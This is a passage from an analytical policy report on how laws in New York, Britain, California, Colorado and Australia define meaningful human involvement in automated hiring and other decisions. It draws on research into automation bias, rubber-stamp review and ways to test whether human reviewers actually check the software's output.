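The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

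The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for businesses. The number of companies that broke the law could be lower than 17, since one company could account for several instances and an employer could still argue that its tool was never covered. Still, the large gap suggests that the department missed signs of non-compliance that another public body could find.

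The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Wright and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They say enforcement depends on complaints, and they knew of no complaints when they published their study. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover it sends no notice, so candidates have little reason to complain.

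The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department has promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI predicts stronger and more structured enforcement, but it sells bias audits and so benefits if employers believe this. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among the main developments for employers that use AI.

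More inspections would help find employers that have never heard of the law or are hiding an audit. They would be less effective against an employer that claims its hiring managers give the score little weight, because an inspector would have to reconstruct how those managers made past decisions. Unlike a provider that relies on the EU AI Act's Article 6(3) filter, the employer does not have to register the tool or document why it considers the tool exempt.

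## Definitions of human involvement in Britain, California and Colorado

New York's rule depends on how much weight an employer gives a hiring tool's score. Britain and California define what a human reviewer must contribute, while Colorado has passed a law that depends on how much software influences a decision. These definitions apply differently to the employer from the Quebec example, whose software recommends rejecting 800 of the 1,000 job applications it receives.

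### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A keeps the word "solely" and defines a decision as solely automated if it was made with "no meaningful human involvement". This writes into law roughly what the EU authorities' WP251 guidelines already said about token reviews. The rules still apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

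The Act requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider, "among other things", how far the decision depends on profiling. It names no other factors, so regulators and courts have to decide how much the reviewer's time, training and authority matter.

Organisations also gain less than before by avoiding the rules, because the ban on solely automated decisions now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data. An employer that uses ordinary data may automate rejections if it tells candidates about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Quebec's law is similar.

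British businesses had long lobbied for changes to the rules on automated decisions. According to an article published by Chambers, a legal directory, they often did so without realising that such decisions were already legal and needed human oversight only in some circumstances. Critics of the bill argued that human involvement was working as a safety net, though it did not solve every problem. They pointed out that the government's welfare department cited human involvement as a key safeguard in its use of software to detect benefit fraud.

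Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can adjust the test without a new Act by making regulations on whether certain kinds of cases have meaningful human involvement. Parliament has to approve the regulations. They could close a loophole, for example by ruling out reviewers who never open the file, but they could also declare that a quick confirmation is enough in fraud cases.

The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A "reject" button on an officer's screen could therefore take a decision outside the definition, even if no officer ever presses it.

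### The British regulator's draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, set out its reading of the new test in March 2026. Its draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), uses "ADM" for solely automated decisions with significant effects. It expects a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
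- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer has to do this for every person. Spot checks are not enough, because people whose cases go unchecked still receive solely automated decisions. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO says the complexity of profiling often makes it hard for reviewers to explain or challenge a result.

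To show that it is outside the rules, the employer would need a record for each of the 800 candidates and proof of the recruiter's training and authority. The quickest process that plausibly meets the criteria is for a trained recruiter to open each application, compare it with the software's reasons and note a conclusion. At two minutes per application, this again takes almost 27 hours.

One of the ICO's examples suggests that a fairly limited review may be enough. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, though its example does not mention asking the employee for an explanation, such as cancelled trains or a faulty clock.

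Under the ICO's guidance, a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not make a decision of its own. An employer could therefore also argue that software that rejects everyone with less than five years' experience makes no decision. That argument is plausible if the software only compares one number with another. It is much weaker if the software first calculates a score for each candidate and then applies a cut-off, because calculating the score involves evaluating the person.

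The ICO considered going further by specifying which stages of automation include meaningful human involvement. Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), says the ICO combined this option with a wider review of technical measures and rejected the package as too hard to deliver. Employers therefore have criteria to apply but no minimum review time or override rate.

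The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by DCMS, the government department responsible. The consultation on the draft guidance has closed, and the ICO's list of planned guidance gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also due.

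Public bodies gain less than private firms from avoiding Article 22A. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that other rules still require human review and transparency for many automated decisions outside the old Article 22.

### "Decision support" in British recruitment

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers volunteered information about their recruitment to the ICO. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). But the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many of the employers using automation were probably making solely automated decisions, and that they lacked some of the safeguards the law requires.

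The findings come from employers that volunteered to talk to a regulator, not from an audit or a representative sample. These employers may be more careful than most, in which case the problem could be worse elsewhere. The findings also do not show that employers deliberately avoided the law. If a recruiter reads the applications that pass the software's filter, a manager may honestly believe that people make the decisions and forget about the candidates the software filtered out.

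Misclassification of this kind would also affect official statistics. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which only 1% of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that the figures are low because many systems retain some human involvement. Its recruitment findings suggest that the figures may also be low because some organisations overestimate what their reviewers contribute.

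Another survey the ICO cites found that 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and 67% reported significant checking. These answers do not show whether anyone checked every case, had the authority to change the result or looked at anything besides the output.

### California's three requirements

California's privacy agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), has written a more detailed definition into binding regulations. They apply to technology that uses personal information and either replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the regulations, under which a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they:

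- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who confirms 800 rejections without opening an application would fail the second requirement. The employer would then have to tell candidates about the technology before using it, and let them see details of how it was used. It might also have to let them opt out. These duties apply only to significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so nobody knows yet how the agency will enforce the definition.

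The employer can prove it meets the first requirement with a training record and the third with a job description. The second is harder to prove and takes more work, because the recruiter has to look at everything relevant in each application. An employer could reduce this work by defining "relevant" narrowly and showing the recruiter a score beside a short extract from the résumé. The definition sets no minimum time and does not require reviewers to disagree with the software in any case, so a recruiter who analyses every case and always reaches the same conclusion as the software could satisfy it.

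If a recruiter costs $40 an hour and spends two minutes on each rejection, reviewing all 800 costs about $1,070. Suppose complying with the rules on automated decisions costs $5,000 a year, an invented figure. The two-minute reviews would then be cheaper for any employer with fewer than 3,750 rejections a year. At the same rate, reviewing the 368,536 applications that NYU Langone received in a year would cost about $491,000. An employer of that size would probably find it cheaper to comply, unless it expected a single click to pass as review.

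An article in the National Law Review explains that organisations can use these technologies and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities" if there is enough human involvement. This is legitimate legal advice, because the regulations distinguish technology that replaces people from technology that assists them. But it may lead a business to design its review around the three requirements without considering whether the review helps applicants.

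### How the Californian definition became narrower

The agency's earlier draft was much broader. According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, it covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. The last phrase meant that the technology's output was a key factor in a person's decision. An employer would therefore have owed the duties even if a recruiter read every application in full, provided the software's score was a key factor.

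Business groups objected to the draft. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its powers and interfering with the legislature's and governor's work on automated decisions. It also criticised the *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the economic assessment prepared for the agency. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution to avoid stifling the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

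The agency published a narrower text in May 2025. It removed "substantially facilitate" and several other triggers, including profiling people for behavioural advertising. The board adopted this text in July without further substantive changes, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. State officials approved the rules on 23 September, according to White & Case's *CPPA finalizes rules on ADMT, risk assessments, and cybersecurity audits requirements*.

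Some commenters still thought the definition too broad. Another feared that, because the term "artificial intelligence" had been removed, companies would claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA rejected both objections in its published replies, saying that the definition covers any technology that uses computation to replace human decisions, including AI. The fear about AI was therefore probably misplaced, and adding a human reviewer is a more promising way to avoid the definition.

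The final rules also require a business to assess the risks of certain automated processing based on the systematic observation of job applicants, students or employees. If an employer used such processing in video interviews, for example, adding a recruiter to review the results would not necessarily remove this duty. But the agency deleted a passage that would have required businesses to evaluate the need for human involvement as part of their risk assessments.

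### What the narrower rules save businesses

The agency's estimates give some idea of how much the changes save businesses. The ten-year totals below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The first-year totals are calculated from an article in the National Law Review, which reports a first-year saving of about $2.25 billion, or 64%.

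| The agency's estimate | Earlier draft | Narrower text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package, ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion | 50% |
| Whole package, first year | About $3.5 billion | About $1.3 billion | 64% |
| Rules on automated decisions only | No dollar figure reported | No dollar figure reported | 83% |

Deleting "substantially facilitate" accounts for only part of the $4.9 billion saving, because the agency also cut back the package's requirements for cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The 83% reduction is a better guide to the deletion's effect, though the agency also removed other uses that would have triggered the rules. The estimates still show why businesses fight over a few words in a definition. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the revised rules on automated decisions as "cut to the bone".

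The estimates cover little of what the public lost. The CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that the final package will cost $4.8 billion over ten years and bring benefits of $282 billion. The benefit it quantifies is a reduction in cybercrime, and it acknowledges that many others cannot be quantified. A rejected candidate's chance to find out why software scored them badly would be one of these. The estimates therefore count a narrower definition as a saving for employers without counting the loss to candidates.

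The agency can change the wording again if it works badly. When the board adopted the rules, board member Alastair Mactaggart said that "nothing is written in stone", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's 2024 AI act was broader, although it never came into force. It covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The employer's software would have met this test even if a recruiter read every application, since a low score could keep a candidate from getting an interview.

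The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). Governor Jared Polis, who had been concerned about the act since 2024, signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The bill had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

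Colorado's current statute, SB 26-189, covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. A National Law Review article (2026) describes material influence as the tool playing a "meaningful role" in the decision. The statute applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

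The old test was whether the output could alter the outcome. The new wording, "materially influences", suggests that the output must actually have mattered, which could make it harder to show that a particular decision is covered. But the new test, like the old one, does not require the software to replace a person. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) considers that the law still applies broadly to AI in consequential decisions.

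The legislature reduced the duties more clearly than the scope. It removed a general duty of reasonable care and requirements for annual impact assessments after critics said these would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies instead have duties of transparency and documentation, and consumers have rights when a tool materially influences a decision. This is a substantial concession to businesses, but a drawback for applicants, because the law does not require anyone to check a tool for discrimination before a company starts using it.

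To escape the new law, the employer would have to show that the software's score played no meaningful role in its decisions. Careful review would not exempt the employer if the reviewers relied on the score. The safest method is to have recruiters reach their own conclusions before they see the score, but reading all 1,000 applications at five minutes each takes 83 hours and costs about $3,300. The cheapest method, in theory, is a policy that describes the score as one consideration among many, as SCHUFA and its customers did in Germany. Whether this works will depend on how strictly the attorney general and courts interpret "materially".

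Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law requires those rules to clarify the disclosures, so they may not define how much influence is material. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a candidate who suspects that a score decided the outcome cannot sue the employer under it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. If each of the 800 rejections counted as a violation, the maximum would be $16 million.

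### Australia's disclosure duty

Australia will require organisations to disclose some automated decision-making from 10 December 2026. The duty covers a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A program that ranks candidates for a recruiter would probably meet this test, even if the recruiter reviewed the candidates carefully.

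The organisation's privacy policy has to describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. An employer has little reason to avoid this duty, because writing a paragraph takes less work than reviewing even a few dozen applications. It could still argue that a program which only extracts skills from résumés is too far removed from the decision to be "directly" related to it. The benefit to candidates is also small, because they cannot learn from a general statement in a privacy policy how the software assessed their own applications.

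### One employer under four definitions

The definitions give different results for the same recruitment process. The table shows the likely results, assuming that hiring counts as a consequential decision in Colorado, as it did under the 2024 act.

| What happens to the 800 applications | Britain | California | Colorado | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter rejects them all with one click | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
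| A trained recruiter spends two minutes on each and nearly always agrees with the software | Unclear | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| The recruiter studies each one, gives the score some weight and often disagrees | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the score's role | Probably covered |
| The recruiter decides without seeing the score | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

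Britain and California could differ on the two-minute review because the ICO expects the reviewer to have an actual impact on the outcome, while California's definition depends on what the reviewer knows, examines and has the authority to do. If the recruiter reinstated 16 of the 800 candidates, the employer could point out that the review got 16 people an interview. A critic could answer that the software's recommendation stood in 98% of cases. Neither figure shows how many of the other 784 candidates a careful reviewer would have reinstated.

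## What human reviewers do with automated recommendations

A recruiter who reinstates 16 of 800 candidates rejected by software has an override rate of 2%. Laws that exempt decisions in which a person takes part rely on that person to correct the software when it is wrong. But reviewers may follow a machine's advice without questioning it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, or disregard the advice even when it is good, which they call algorithm aversion. A reviewer may also approve everything simply because the employer allows twenty seconds per case. Training might reduce automation bias, but it would not give reviewers more time for each case.

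### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software used 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and interview answers. It put about 30% of people in the third profile, meant for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

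Clerks could accept or refuse the computed profile. According to early statistics, they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a refusal.

Clerks probably accepted some results that they did not trust. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. These opinions do not show how many profiles were wrong, so an override rate below 1% could still mean that the software was nearly always right.

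The override rate also leaves out some of the clerks' influence. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), by the researcher who also wrote AlgorithmWatch's account, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) similarly found that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. They had an opportunity to do this in the interview, where they had to match a person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options. A clerk could have chosen a different option before the computer calculated the profile, and the records would then show that the clerk accepted the result.

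A court asking whether these decisions were "solely" automated might therefore have had to answer differently for different job centres, or even different clerks. No court had to answer that question. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided what data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap it by December 2019.

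### Cigna's doctors

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) described how one of the largest insurers handled these reviews. Cigna's PXDX process compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for that diagnosis. Doctors then sign off on the rejections in batches. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

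At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. Three Cigna doctors made about 264,000 of the denials. One of them denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed and more than 10,000 hours at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

If the figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' files. The figure does not show how many denials were wrong, because a simple list can correctly identify which tests an insurance plan covers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

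Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna has also said the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Even if that is true, it has little bearing on the quality of the review, since a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple list as easily as that of a language model.

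The number of appeals is also a poor measure of mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. The bills are typically a few hundred dollars, and former employees said many patients pay them to avoid the trouble of appealing.

No court has yet decided what the doctors did. Courthouse News reported that in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the patients' case proceed because Cigna itself requires a doctor to assess whether care is necessary. He dismissed a separate claim to benefits under the patients' insurance plans. In August 2026 the parties were still questioning witnesses and asked for more time in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

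### Screening candidates with biased advice

Researchers can rarely tell from field data what a reviewer would have decided without the software, but they can in experiments, where they control the advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people online in the United States to choose job candidates, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

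The researchers simulated the AI advice so that they could set its bias. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. In the severe bias, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. They tested both biases in favour of each group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did (estimated) |
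|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, the participants' choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor made different choices after seeing them.

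The design probably exaggerates how readily reviewers would follow bad advice. The four candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject the AI's choice, and following it did not produce a worse hire. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. But real recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates, and discrimination can easily go unnoticed there. A recruiter who looks at one shortlist cannot tell whether the software favours White candidates across hundreds.

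The researchers also tested a possible remedy by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use this test in bias training. These participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the test helps.

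### Professionals who often ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a study (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

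The applicants were real people. Those applying for jobs had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and those applying for loans had earlier received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to use a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to use a "generic" AI that took both into account. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

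Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion and report no automation bias.

The generic AI still made the outcomes discriminatory. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair AI treated men and women about equally, while those using the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality, because the professionals also acted on their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

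This result is a problem for laws that rely on signs of human influence. The professionals had authority, relevant experience and an explanation of the AI's advice, and they often disagreed with that advice. An inspector would probably have accepted their involvement as meaningful, but it did not protect women or Italians from the generic AI.

The professionals may have had a financial reason to accept some discrimination. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The generic AI also appeared to predict performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%), although the researchers did not check this on separate data. In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Reviewers whose employers reward profitable decisions may therefore notice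 a discriminatory recommendation and approve it anyway.

### When review catches mistakes

Reviewers do better when they have information that lets them recognise an error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), examines a child maltreatment hotline in the United States. Software gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case.

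In the Cigna case, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after the company refused to pay $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His appeal shows that a second review by the same company may repeat the first one's mistake, though one case cannot establish how often appeals succeed.

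Explanations of the software's reasoning sometimes help too. Wilson and colleagues cite research that found explanations most useful on difficult tasks, and other research that found people relied on bad advice less often when the task was easy. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had explanations and were still influenced by the generic AI. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override it and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Both requests are sensible, though the experiment did not test whether either would have improved the results.

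### Why a low override rate proves little

The better the software, the less often a good reviewer should override it. Suppose the lender's software makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer would override those 200, or 2% of the total. If only 20 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 0.2%, which is lower than the rate in the Polish job centres.

A higher override rate isn't necessarily better either. If a regulator expected lenders to override 2% of recommendations, a lender could tell its clerks to reverse every fiftieth one without reading it. The table compares such a clerk with three other kinds of reviewer. The attentive reviewer catches 70% of the wrong recommendations but reverses 0.5% of the correct ones. The distrustful reviewer reverses 30% of recommendations, whether or not they are right.

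| Reviewer (all figures invented) | Overrides | Override rate | Errors corrected, out of 200 | Correct recommendations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 189 | 1.9% | 140 | 49 |
| Clicks "confirm" every time | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every fiftieth case | 200 | 2% | about 4 | about 196 |
| Distrustful | 3,000 | 30% | about 60 | about 2,940 |

The attentive reviewer and the one who reverses every fiftieth case have almost the same override rate, but the attentive one corrects 35 times as many errors. The distrustful reviewer has by far the highest rate and does the most damage. An inspector can't tell these reviewers apart without knowing which recommendations were wrong, which may be unknown for real applicants because someone who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it.

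### Testing reviewers with known errors

The lender can get around this by adding test files whose correct answers it already knows. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto their security staff's X-ray screens. Suppose the lender secretly mixes 100 invented applications into the clerk's work. In 50 of them, the software's recommendation contains a planted error, such as counting a repaid loan as unpaid, and the file includes evidence of the repayment. The other 50 recommendations are correct.

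| Reviewer | Planted errors caught, out of 50 | Correct recommendations reversed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | about 35 | 0 or 1 |
| Clicks "confirm" every time | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every fiftieth case | about 1 | about 1 |
| Distrustful | about 15 | about 15 |

The results now differ clearly. A reviewer who reverses 2% of cases at random has only about a 0.3% chance of catching five or more of the planted errors. The correct files are needed because without them a reviewer could get a perfect score by reversing everything.

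A much smaller test can reveal a reviewer who approves recommendations without checking them. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors has about a 0.0006% chance of missing ten in a row. But one who catches only 20% has about an 11% chance, so the lender needs more test files to distinguish a reviewer who checks poorly from one who doesn't check at all.

A lender can rig the test by planting obvious errors or warning its clerks when a test is coming, and clerks may learn to recognise invented applicants. The test also measures only whether clerks notice mistakes visible in an individual file. It would not have exposed the problem in the University of Washington experiment, where each recommendation looked reasonable on its own and the bias appeared only across many decisions. To find that kind of error, the lender has to compare outcomes for different groups.

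### Apparent and actual involvement

In *Strange Loops* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser distinguish whether a person really controls a decision from whether a person appears to, two questions that laws on automated decisions often treat as one. Either can be true without the other.

| | A person appears to decide | A machine appears to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A person really decides | A loan officer studies the file and reaches a conclusion | A company advertises an automated service but secretly has workers do the job |
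| A machine really decides | A clerk confirms every refusal without reading it | A website refuses the application and says that it did so automatically |

They argue that a mismatch harms individuals, who cannot make sensible choices about a system they misunderstand, and makes automation harder for society to govern. For example, the applicant whom the clerk refuses might not ask how the software works because the letter has a person's name on it.

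One reply is that even an apparent human role has some value, because a named employee can be held responsible and has at least the chance to stop an absurd result. This argument is stronger if the employee has time to do so. It is unfair to blame a clerk for an error that nobody could have found in twenty seconds. The distinction between real and apparent human roles is also less clear in practice than in the table. Some of the Polish clerks really decided and others only appeared to, although they all used the same software and the same button.

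### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because a government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. The agency and the software company can also blame that official when something goes wrong.

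He proposes that a government agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification before the agency adopts the system.

The evidence above supports much, but not all, of the first part of Green's argument. The hotline staff did catch wrong scores, so people are not generally incapable of oversight. Green could answer that a law cannot assume every office resembles the hotline. Both points are consistent with requiring evidence for each system, which a test with planted errors could supply.

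Defenders of human review can also argue that accuracy is not its only purpose. An applicant may have circumstances that no data set contains, and being heard by a person can matter to her even if the result stays the same. This is a good reason to give people a hearing, but a weaker reason to exempt human-reviewed decisions from other safeguards, since most definitions of human involvement do not require a hearing.

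The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Researchers would have to show that governments adopt worse systems, or keep them longer, because a person signs off on the results. The Polish government did present its software as a tool that left the final decision to staff, but it introduced the software despite criticism from the data protection authority and might have done so without making that claim. Green wrote about governments, and his remedy of public approval is hard to apply to a private lender. His demand for evidence still applies, because when a lender claims an exemption on the grounds that its clerks review every case, only the lender can measure whether they do.

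## Drafting choices that make avoidance harder, and their costs

An employer's software scores 1,000 job applicants and shows a recruiter the top 50. The recruiter reads those 50 applications and never sees the other 950. In a second version, the recruiter also clicks "confirm" beside each of the 1,000 results without opening any more applications, which takes 50 minutes at three seconds per click.

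The table compares how each law would treat the two versions, assuming the law applies to this employer and is in force. It includes *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to US federal agencies. M-25-21 requires agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects.

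| Law | Does it apply if the recruiter sees only the top 50? | After 1,000 clicks | Does the recruiter's conduct matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, for the other 950 | Unchanged if the clicks had no real influence | Yes |
| Britain | Probably, for the other 950 | Unchanged, because a bare click is not meaningful | Yes |
| Quebec | Probably, for the other 950 | May change to no, if any human involvement is enough | Yes |
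| California | Probably | Unchanged, because the recruiter analysed nothing | Yes |
| New York City | Yes | Unchanged, because the score still decides alone | Yes, if other criteria outweigh the score |
| Colorado | Yes | Unchanged | Yes, if the recruiter decides without the score |
| US federal agencies (M-25-21) | Yes | Unchanged | Yes |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Unchanged | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Unchanged | No |
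| Australia | Probably | Unchanged | Hardly |

The clicks may change the answer as a matter of law only in Quebec. Elsewhere they could even hurt the employer. In the first version, the employer can say that nobody rejected the 950 applicants and that they stayed under consideration until it filled the job, but a confirmed rejection is clearly a decision.

In practice, the clicks help the employer more than the table suggests. Under seven of the ten laws, whether the law applies depends on what the recruiter did or how much the score counted. The clicks give the employer 1,000 records with a person's name on them, and an applicant or regulator would have to show that those records don't reflect real review.

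### The routes each choice closes

Legislators can make avoidance harder through a law's definition of automation, the duties it imposes or its procedure for claiming an exemption. Each choice below leaves at least one other way to avoid the law.

| Drafting choice | Route it closes | Route it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger on purpose or stakes | Adding a clerk | Rewriting the stated purpose, or disputing the stakes |
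| "Assists or replaces" | Calling a score advice | Saying that the tool only displays information |
| Criteria for the reviewer | The bare click | A review that meets the criteria but corrects nothing |
| Ignoring human involvement when classifying | Pointing to a person at the end of the process | Describing the software's task as minor |
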